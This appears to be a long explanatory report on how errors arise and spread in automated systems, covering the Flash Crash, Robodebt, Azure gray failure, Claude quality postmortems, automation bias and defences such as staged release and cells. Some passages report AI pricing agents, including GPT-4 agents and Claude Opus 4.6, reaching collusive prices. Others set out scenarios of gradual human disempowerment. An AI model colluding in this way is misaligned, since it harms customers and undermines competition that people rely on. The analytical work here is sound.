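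One day, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, as its instructions required. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

Leveson stresses that the software and the other components all worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Safety, unlike reliability, depends on how the components act together, so the same reliable valve can be safe in one plant and unsafe in another.

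In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident is a failure to enforce a safety constraint. An investigator starts with a rule the whole system had to obey, such as "the cooling must match the amount of catalyst", then asks which person, program or institution should have enforced it, what information that enforcer had, and why its control was inadequate. The answer may be managers, regulators or legislators, several levels above the machinery.

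This approach suits Robodebt well. Cabinet and the Ombudsman could both have enforced the legal rule that debts must be based on actual fortnightly earnings, but officials gave them false information. Someone looking only for broken components would have missed this.

A weakness of STAMP as a theory of why accidents happen is that it is hard to disprove. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented it. STAMP's value depends on whether it helps engineers find the missing constraints early, which is the purpose of STPA, a hazard analysis built on it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson argues for such tools on the grounds that most of the older ones are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about causes.

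The model also works best where somebody is responsible for the whole system. The chemical plant had an owner who could change the instructions. Only Amazon was in charge of profnath and bordeebook together, and only in a loose sense.

### The Flash Crash

Financial markets have the same problem on a much larger scale. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as FOW reports in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

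*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to an investor who was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect an existing investment. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an algorithm sent the orders to market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

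Tying sales to volume is normally a cautious rule, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts only briefly, and they began selling the contracts back and forth to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their holdings by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

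The algorithm's own sales can cause it to sell more. In a simplified example, suppose each contract it sells changes hands k times within the next minute. That adds k contracts to the volume, and the algorithm responds by selling 9% of that number, or 0.09k more contracts. Once k reaches 12, each contract sold leads the algorithm to sell more than one further contract, so its sales keep growing. Real trading was less regular, but the rule meant to limit the investor's effect on the market could instead increase it.

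The fall in E-mini prices stopped after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the regulators' account, saying that the investor's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being filled and that more than half of the contracts were sold after prices had begun to recover. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, and the CFTC held that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash.

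None of these triggers explains the crash alone. Sarao had used the same trick on many other days, and the market had absorbed equally large sales before. The investigators had better evidence of how the fall accelerated than of what started it. The crash is strong evidence that automated rules can destabilise each other in a real market with many participants. It is weaker evidence for Perrow's claim that nobody can foresee such events, because an engineer who had studied the selling rule might have asked what would happen when volume rose without new buyers.

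### High prices without an agreement

The book's price was so absurd that probably nobody paid it. But pricing programs can also set prices that are only somewhat too high, without any instruction to collude, and then everyone who buys overpays.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simulated two competing firms whose programs learned by trial and error. Each program kept a table of how profitable it expected every price to be, given both firms' previous prices. It occasionally tried a price at random and updated the table with the result. The programs could not communicate, and their only aim was their own firm's profit. The researchers measured

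Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means the firms do as well as a single monopolist. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, Δ typically settled between 0.7 and 0.9. If competition would earn each firm $100 a week and a perfect cartel $150, a Δ of 0.8 means each earns $140.

The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other once. The second program answered with a price cut of its own, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. This response can make cooperation pay. Suppose undercutting would bring in $180 for one week, followed by $100 in every later week as the price war continues. Staying at $140 is at least as good if

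δ ≥ (180 − 140) / (180 − 100) = 0.5

where δ is the value a firm places on a dollar of next week's profit compared with a dollar today. Firms normally value next week's money almost as much as this week's, so the condition is easy to meet.

Later researchers questioned whether the programs had learned a strategy of punishment. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that high prices in such simulations can result from programs that stop experimenting too soon and never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause, because better learning would fix insufficient experimentation but might strengthen a real strategy of punishment.

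Language models can reach prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), where agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms, with instructions to seek long-term profit. Prices were lower when a small change to the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. In their written plans, agents without this reminder more often expressed concern about starting a price war. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the later price-fixing by Claude Opus 4.6 in the vending-machine test suggests that more capable models still have this tendency.

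There is less evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. In a 2020 working paper, they found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose by about 28% when both adopted the software and didn't change when only one did. They had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern in margins, but the pattern doesn't show how the programs reached those prices.

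### Kinds of multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together, such as when several agents make clashing travel bookings. In conflict, their goals differ and they end up worse off than necessary. In collusion, they cooperate where people need them to compete or check each other.

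Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors separately from the three failures, including unstable feedback, selection pressures, and network effects that spread errors. The division is useful because the booksellers' programs don't fit neatly under any of the three failures. The danger came from the feedback loop between the programs, which were not working together or designed to harm each other. Such a loop could also form between programs that share a goal.

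The evidence for the categories is uneven. Unstable feedback has moved real markets. Collusion has appeared repeatedly in simulations, and petrol prices provide some evidence of it. For the most capable AI agents, the evidence for many of the risks in the classification is still limited to theory or small experiments.

### Could whole institutions drift?

Several researchers have extended the idea to companies, governments and whole economies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure. Police can count reported crimes more easily than they can measure safety, and a company can tell whether it persuaded customers more easily than whether it helped them. Christiano fears that as automated systems get better at pursuing the measures, the gap between the measures and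 what people want will widen, and people will gradually lose the ability to correct it.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management to keep up with competitors. They trade with each other faster than people can follow, and any company that slows down loses business. Eventually their combined production uses up resources that humans need to live. Replacing one company's AI wouldn't help, because another company would take over its role. The story resembles the booksellers' loop in that respect, although no experiment has measured the gain of the loop Critch describes.

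*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason institutions might stop serving people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to pay some attention to what people want. If AI does most of the work, that pressure weakens. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' consent. It also argues that the effects could reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

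Critics can reply that an AI adviser that served a company's shareholders would warn them before the company helped destroy their water supply, so the disaster would require misaligned components. Critch answers that owners may understand the danger and still be unable to prevent it alone, just as a single fishing crew can't save a stock of fish by staying in port. But good advisers might help the owners negotiate and enforce an agreement, so the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up competition more than it helps people cooperate.

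Institutions also serve people for reasons other than economic dependence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote and have families who would object to cuts. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income. These examples weaken but don't refute the claim that people who aren't economically necessary will lose their influence. Pensioners live among workers on whom the state still depends, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

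Nobody has observed the full process that Critch or Kulveit and colleagues describe. The nearest evidence concerns individual steps. Robodebt needed fewer officers who might have resisted an unlawful policy, which is the kind of dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to erode. But court cases still ended the programme.

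## Why do these errors go unnoticed for so long?

Robodebt ran for more than four years before court cases ended it, and for about fifteen years the Post Office prosecuted people based on Horizon's figures. Many of the people harmed knew early that something was wrong. Officials sometimes ignored or hid the warnings, but several causes of delay would affect even an agency that wanted to find its mistakes.

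### Averages hide concentrated harm

Suppose the benefits agency approves 90% of claims until the double-counting fault enters its eligibility program. The fault then causes 5,000 wrongful refusals a month among the 50,000 people with irregular earnings. Approvals fall to 80% in that group, but only to 89.5% overall.

An outside auditor might compare a sample of files from before the change with a sample from afterwards. The number of files needed from each period is about

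n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates before and after. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For claimants in general, the auditor needs about 58,000 files from each period. For people with irregular earnings, about 200 are enough.

The lower figure assumes that the auditor knows which group to look at. If the auditor tests 100 groups at the 5% level, chance alone will make about five of them seem to have changed. Dividing the 5% by 100 corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 470 files from the affected group, and a random sample would need about 9,300 files to include that many. This is still far fewer than 58,000, but the auditor can't form the group if the agency stores only a monthly total and doesn't record whether earnings are irregular.

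The agency has records of all one million decisions, and a fall of half a percentage point in the approval rate across that many cases is much too large to be due to chance. But it could have an innocent explanation, such as a change in who applies, so a manager who noticed it might reasonably do nothing. Rechecking decisions is a better way to find the errors than counting approvals. A random sample of a thousand files would contain about five wrong refusals, all of people with two employers, though the person checking would have to recognise them as wrong.

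### Gray failure

A crashed computer is easy to notice because it stops responding. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a subtler problem at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The paper defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user of a system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor registers it as healthy. Many servers send a regular signal, or heartbeat, to show that they are running. If the program that handles requests gets stuck but the heartbeat continues, the monitor still registers the server as healthy and does not start a repair.

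In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines had severe trouble reaching the network. The monitor received their heartbeats through an internal channel that still worked, so it took no action until a customer complained. In another case, a reporting bug hid that a storage server was running out of room. The storage manager kept sending it data until the server crashed, then sent more after it restarted. A failure detector eventually removed the server, which put more pressure on the others until they failed in the same way.

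Spare equipment can make gray failure more common. Suppose a request goes out to m servers, each time through one of n switches chosen at random. The chance that it passes through a particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

or 99.5% with 10 switches and 50 servers. If one switch silently loses some of its traffic, it can therefore delay almost every request. Adding more switches protects against a crash, because traffic goes around a dead switch, but it also adds more switches that might fail silently.

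Huang and colleagues report that, in their experience, gray failure causes most cloud incidents, though they give no count. The benefits agency could have the same problem without any faulty equipment. If its monitors count a case as complete once a letter has gone out, they record every wrongful refusal as a success.

### Three bugs in Claude

Errors in AI services are especially likely to go unnoticed, because the services still return answers when quality drops. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude models' responses in August and September 2025.

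| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers | 25 August | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, share not given | 2 September |
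| New code set off a hidden compiler bug that could discard the most probable next word | 25 August | Some to Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models, share not given | 4 to 12 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

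The share of requests hit by the first fault was a poor measure of how many people it affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

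Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were too noisy to show a small change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

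Much the same thing happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April:

- Anthropic reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, to make it faster, and reversed the decision after users objected.
- An update that should have cleared old reasoning once from idle sessions cleared it at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things.
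- A new instruction to keep answers short made its programming worse.

The second of these passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The short-answer instruction had also passed several weeks of testing. Engineers saw a 3% drop on one test only when they ran a broader set, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

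Many of Anthropic's customers are programmers who use the product all day and post examples where others can see them. A benefits claimant usually receives one decision and can't compare it with anyone else's, so a fault of the same size could go unnoticed for much longer at a benefits agency.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers may accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy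 fell from 80% to 20%.

Training doesn't remove people's tendency to over-trust automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis worked through six written cases. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

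Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. Neither shows how well the doctors would have done alone, so part of each drop comes from the loss of useful help rather than harm from bad advice. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion might also have followed the same suggestion from a colleague.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these effects by changing only the stated source of a score. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, which the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the revised marks of teachers who thought it came from an AI were 22% further from the objective mark than those of teachers who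 thought it came from a person. The stated source made no clear difference when the score was too lenient. This is worrying for a benefits agency, where a wrongful refusal is the harsh kind of error.

People also miss some kinds of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules on which emissions count. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

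Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard the rules were as much as deference to AI. Either way, the agency's reviewers would probably notice the lost decimal point on a pay slip but often miss the double-counted wage, which only someone who knows the rule would recognize as an error.

If staff rechecked a random 10% of decisions, they would see about 500 of the month's 5,000 wrongful refusals and, at a detection rate of 31%, correct about 155. Those corrections would be ample evidence of a fault if somebody sorted them by cause. If reviewers only fix individual files, the program keeps refusing the same kind of claimant, much as Robodebt continued after people won their appeals.

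People can miss these errors even when they see the consequences. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had doctors treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted into groups with high and low sensitivity to a drug. The doctors saw the result after each treatment, which was enough to discover that the groups were alike. In one version, patients recovered just as often without the drug. The doctors failed to notice, according to DHInsights, and did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study.

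Other research is more encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in the other 38, which was 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

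Some reviewers are also more likely than others to accept wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The West Point group had about 61% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy examples, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their own work. Many of the studies that found strong effects used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging.

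Reviewers can also ignore some of a machine's scores and not others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A fault that produces extreme scores, as a lost decimal point might, would affect the cases where staff rely on the score most.

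The experiments suggest that reviewers who know the work do catch errors, but catch the fewest where the rule is hard to apply. Most of the experiments also contain far more errors than a working system would. A reviewer who sees one wrong decision in 200 has less reason to stay alert than a radiologist who sees one in three.

### When decisions become data

Some systems learn from data that their own decisions produced, and that data can appear to confirm a mistake. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues represent police records as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. In this model, the police draw a ball at random each day, patrol the matching district and add another ball of that colour if they find a crime.

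Suppose crime is equally common in two districts, North and South, but past patrols have produced 60 records from North and 40 from South. If a system forecasts crime from these records and assigns patrols in proportion, North gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. The forecast keeps matching the data, even though the districts' records differ only because of where police patrolled.

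If crime is more common in North, North's share of patrols climbs towards 100%, however small the difference. Suppose crime is twice as common there and each district starts with 50 records. On the average path, North gets about 90% of the patrols by the time the police have 4,500 records, although only two-thirds of the crime happens there. If crime were only 10% more common in North, the same shift would take more records than any police force will ever collect. The loop is therefore most dangerous where the real difference is large, or where a program sends every patrol to the district with the highest score.

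In the model, crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues show that the police can correct it by giving less weight to crimes officers find in heavily patrolled districts. The benefits agency's risk score is vulnerable to the same kind of loop because it is trained on past investigations.

The evidence from actual policing is mixed. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) reported on a Los Angeles trial that compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when analysts chose them. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly. This counts against the claim that the software made arrests more biased than they already were, but the trial couldn't reveal a bias that the software and the analysts shared.

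Language models can also train on text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on encyclopedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. The text got worse and eventually became repetitive nonsense. They call this model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare cases.

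If an agency drew each new set of records only from the previous one, it would lose its knowledge of unusual claimants first, and its average accuracy would hardly change. If one record in 1,000 describes an unusual kind of claim, a new set of 1,000 drawn at random has a 37% chance of containing none. Once lost, that kind of claim can never return, and the chance that it has vanished after ten generations is about 84%.

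The usual reply is that the original data can be kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the real data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting value, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Shumailov and colleagues also saw only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

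Keeping old records is a good way to address model collapse, but it won't remove a systematic fault from those records. If past decisions wrongly refused people with two jobs, a new eligibility model trained on them would learn to do the same, and a test on other records from the same archive would count those refusals as correct.

### Getting used to warning signs

People inside an organisation may see a problem clearly and, over time, stop regarding it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually began to treat some of it as an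 acceptable risk.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Managers overruled them. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and those flights had launched in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights with data. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

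If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission drew its line between warm and cold after seeing the data, so the true odds are less extreme. The overall damage rate of 29% hid the 100% rate in the cold, just as the agency's approval rate hides what happens to people with two jobs.

In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision to accept a little more damage relied on the previous one. She rejects the common view that they knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. Her theory is easier to apply after an accident than before, because complex equipment produces odd readings all the time, most of them harmless, and an organisation that stopped for every one would never launch anything. But even without hindsight, the Challenger engineers could have checked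 their growing confidence against the flights that had no damage.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more general pressure in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt. If it crosses the second, staff have more work than they will accept, and if it crosses the third, there is an accident. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both tend to move the organisation towards the third, and people usually can't see exactly where that one is.

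Backup protections make this drift harder to notice. If one check lapses, another usually prevents an accident, so nobody sees an immediate effect. Each department can save a little effort because it expects the others to catch its mistakes. Rasmussen's model doesn't predict when an accident will happen or provide a way to measure the distance to the boundary.

Suppose that after a quiet year, the benefits agency starts cutting the share of decisions it rechecks by a fifth each year. After five cuts, the share has fallen from 10% to about 3.3%. The program still wrongly refuses 5,000 people a month, but staff now find about 50 errors instead of about 155, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

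## What stops an error from spreading?

An agency that takes months to notice an error can still limit how many people the error affects. It can release changes slowly, limit the load on its servers, keep groups of users separate, and check the messages between components. People can also take over from the machines, but only for a small share of cases. Each of these measures still lets errors spread in some ways, and several have themselves caused failures.

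### Staged release

In a staged release, engineers give a change to a few users first, compare the results, and then extend the change or withdraw it. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service that receives the change the canary and the rest the control. If the canary serves 1% of a million people, a fault reaches 10,000 of them. Staged release protects against a faulty rule that would otherwise apply to everyone at once, or a supplier's defect, such as CrowdStrike's, that would otherwise reach every customer in the same hour.

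A canary release, which tries a change on a small group first, can miss a fault if the group is too small. Among 10,000 claimants, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the small drop in approvals from the double-counted wage only about 39% of the time. The same test would almost certainly detect the larger drop among the 500 or so claimants with irregular earnings, if someone checked that group separately.

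The agency could instead run the old and new programs on the same 10,000 cases and have staff read every case where the results differ. The double-counting flaw would produce about 50 differences, all involving people with two employers. The agency can do this before it uses the new program to decide any cases, so nobody suffers from the flaw. But it has to pay for both programs and the staff time, and it won't find a flaw that both programs share.

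It is harder to decide how long to wait before extending a change to more machines. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Amazon waits at least an hour after changing the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, and two to four hours after each later wave. It also waits for a minimum number of requests, such as 100. A hundred requests are enough to reveal a crash, but a fault that affects one request in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in any of them.

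A staged release limits the spread of an error only if each stage lasts long enough for the error to be noticed. If the agency extends a new program to 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of claimants on successive days, but wrongful refusals come to light only through appeals a month later, the program will have applied to everyone for nearly four weeks before the first warning. Month-long stages would solve this, but the release would take months. Robodebt began with a limited release, but this protected nobody because the department expanded the program without properly evaluating its earlier trials.

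The public evidence for staged release comes mostly from companies describing their own practice. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens releases more than 80% of its service changes in stages and credit the method with significant gains in reliability. The main drawback is delay, which matters most when the change is a repair. A security patch that takes a week to reach everyone leaves some machines open to attack for that week.

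A successful first stage also doesn't rule out trouble later. Brooker (2022) points out that a new component can change how the whole system around it behaves. Dozens of the new devices had caused no trouble on the US air traffic network before the one in El Dorado flooded it.

### Circuit breakers, load shedding and retries

Overload spreads when components keep sending work to a server that can't handle it. A circuit breaker is a small program that counts failed or slow requests to a service. When the count gets too high, it immediately rejects new requests for, say, 30 seconds, then lets one through as a test and restores traffic if that one succeeds. With load shedding, the server itself rejects the requests it can't handle in time. If the server can handle only 900 of 1,000 requests, rejecting 100 early is better than answering all 1,000 too late.

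Programs can also wait longer before each new attempt, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, with some random variation. If 1,000 programs lose their connection at the same moment and all retry exactly ten seconds later, they may overload the server again. Random waits of up to ten seconds spread the retries out to about 100 a second.

Spacing doesn't limit the total number of retries, which can multiply along a chain. If a request passes through all five of the agency's components and each sender tries three times, one claim can produce 3⁴ = 81 requests at the last component. A retry budget prevents this by capping retries at a fraction r of new requests. A server whose new requests take up a fraction u of its capacity then stays below its limit if

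u(1 + r) < 1

If normal demand is 85% of capacity, a 10% budget limits the load to 93.5%, which the server can handle. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, normal demand was 95% of capacity, so the same budget would allow 104.5% and the overload could continue. The budget in that case would have to be about 5% or less.

Limits on incoming requests block cascades caused by overload. In October 2025, AWS ended a loop of expiring leases partly by limiting incoming work. But these limits hurt the people whose requests the system turns away, and a badly designed circuit breaker, which stops requests to a failing service, can cut off everyone when the service is failing for only a few.

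None of these limits stops a wrong decision that arrives on time. The agency could build a different kind of breaker that suspends automatic refusals when their number jumps, much as the exchange's five-second pause stopped the fall in E-mini prices. But a breaker set to trip at a 20% rise would miss the double-counted wage, which adds only 5,000 refusals to the agency's usual total of about 100,000 a month.

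### Cells and shuffle sharding

Suppose one office sends the agency a file that crashes any server that reads it. If all eight of the agency's servers share the work, the file moves to another server after each crash until none are left. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the servers into four separate cells of two, each serving a quarter of the offices. The file can then crash only the two servers in its cell, and the offices served by the other cells keep their service.

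Shuffle sharding reduces this share further by letting the pairs overlap. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains that eight servers form

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

different pairs. If the agency spreads its offices evenly over these pairs, only one office in 28 has the same two servers as the office that sent the file. Another 12 in 28 share one server with it and can switch to their other one, and the remaining 15 share none. Route 53, the AWS service that directs internet traffic to customers' websites, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, and no two domains share more than two servers.

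Shuffle sharding depends on retries, because offices that lose one server have to try the other, and retries can themselves overload a service. It also needs spare capacity. By the formula for the ten payment servers, eight servers can handle the loss of two only if they normally run at 75% of capacity or less. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated system for assigning customers to cells can become the new weak point, and that cells that exchange work depend on each other again. In the October 2025 outage, the three Enactors ran separately but changed the same DNS record, so one slow Enactor could take a whole region's database offline.

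Cells contain a crash or a flood of requests, but they don't contain a faulty rule, because every server runs the same program. A claimant's wage would be counted twice whichever pair of servers handled the claim. Cells can limit the spread of such a fault only if they receive changes at different times. According to AWS's *Implement change*, the company avoids changing more than one of a region's separate groups of data centres at once.

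### Checks between agents

Xie and colleagues, who measured how errors spread in groups of AI agents, also built a program that checks every message before the next agent reads it. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The treatment of all other claims depends on the program's mode. Speed mode labels them uncertain and lets them through, Balanced mode looks up those from influential agents such as coordinators, and Strict mode looks up all of them.

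The researchers tested the program with planted errors, some stated plainly and others presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. Without protection, disguised errors reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in five of six frameworks. The table compares the program's results with those of three other defences, averaged over the types of error and three frameworks.

| Defence | Runs that kept the error out of the final result | Runs with a usable result free of the error | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
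|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

In a separate test without any defence, only 2% of runs kept the error out. Xie and colleagues report success in at least 89% of runs, but that is an average, and the Speed mode succeeded in only 58% of runs in its worst setting. Strict used almost twice as many tokens as Balanced to raise the success rate by one or two percentage points, so Balanced looks like the better choice for most purposes.

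Blocking was essential. Without the blocking step, detection kept the error out in only 3% of runs, hardly better than no defence at all.

Such a program would probably work less well at an agency than these figures suggest. The program looked up claims in a knowledge base that the researchers had built, whereas an agency may have no record of what a claimant earned in March. It also treats confirmed claims as trusted, so if it confirms a false claim, it may later block a true one that contradicts it.

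Agencies can also have a coordinator check the other agents' work, which reduced factual errors in the scaling study. But on a planning task whose steps had to follow a strict order, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that every multi-agent arrangement did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Deciding a benefit claim may be more like that task than the financial research at which groups of agents did well, because each step needs the result of the last.

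Using different models for the checks helps, but in programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, it helped less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. Comparing a claim with an employer's pay records would be a more independent check than asking another model. But the comparison has to cover the right period, because Robodebt produced false debts from accurate tax data.

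### When people have to take over

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that a human fallback can quickly run out of capacity. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The worker doesn't steer the car, but the car waits for the worker's answer before moving.

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new. In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had no notable trouble with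 dark signals for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal around 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

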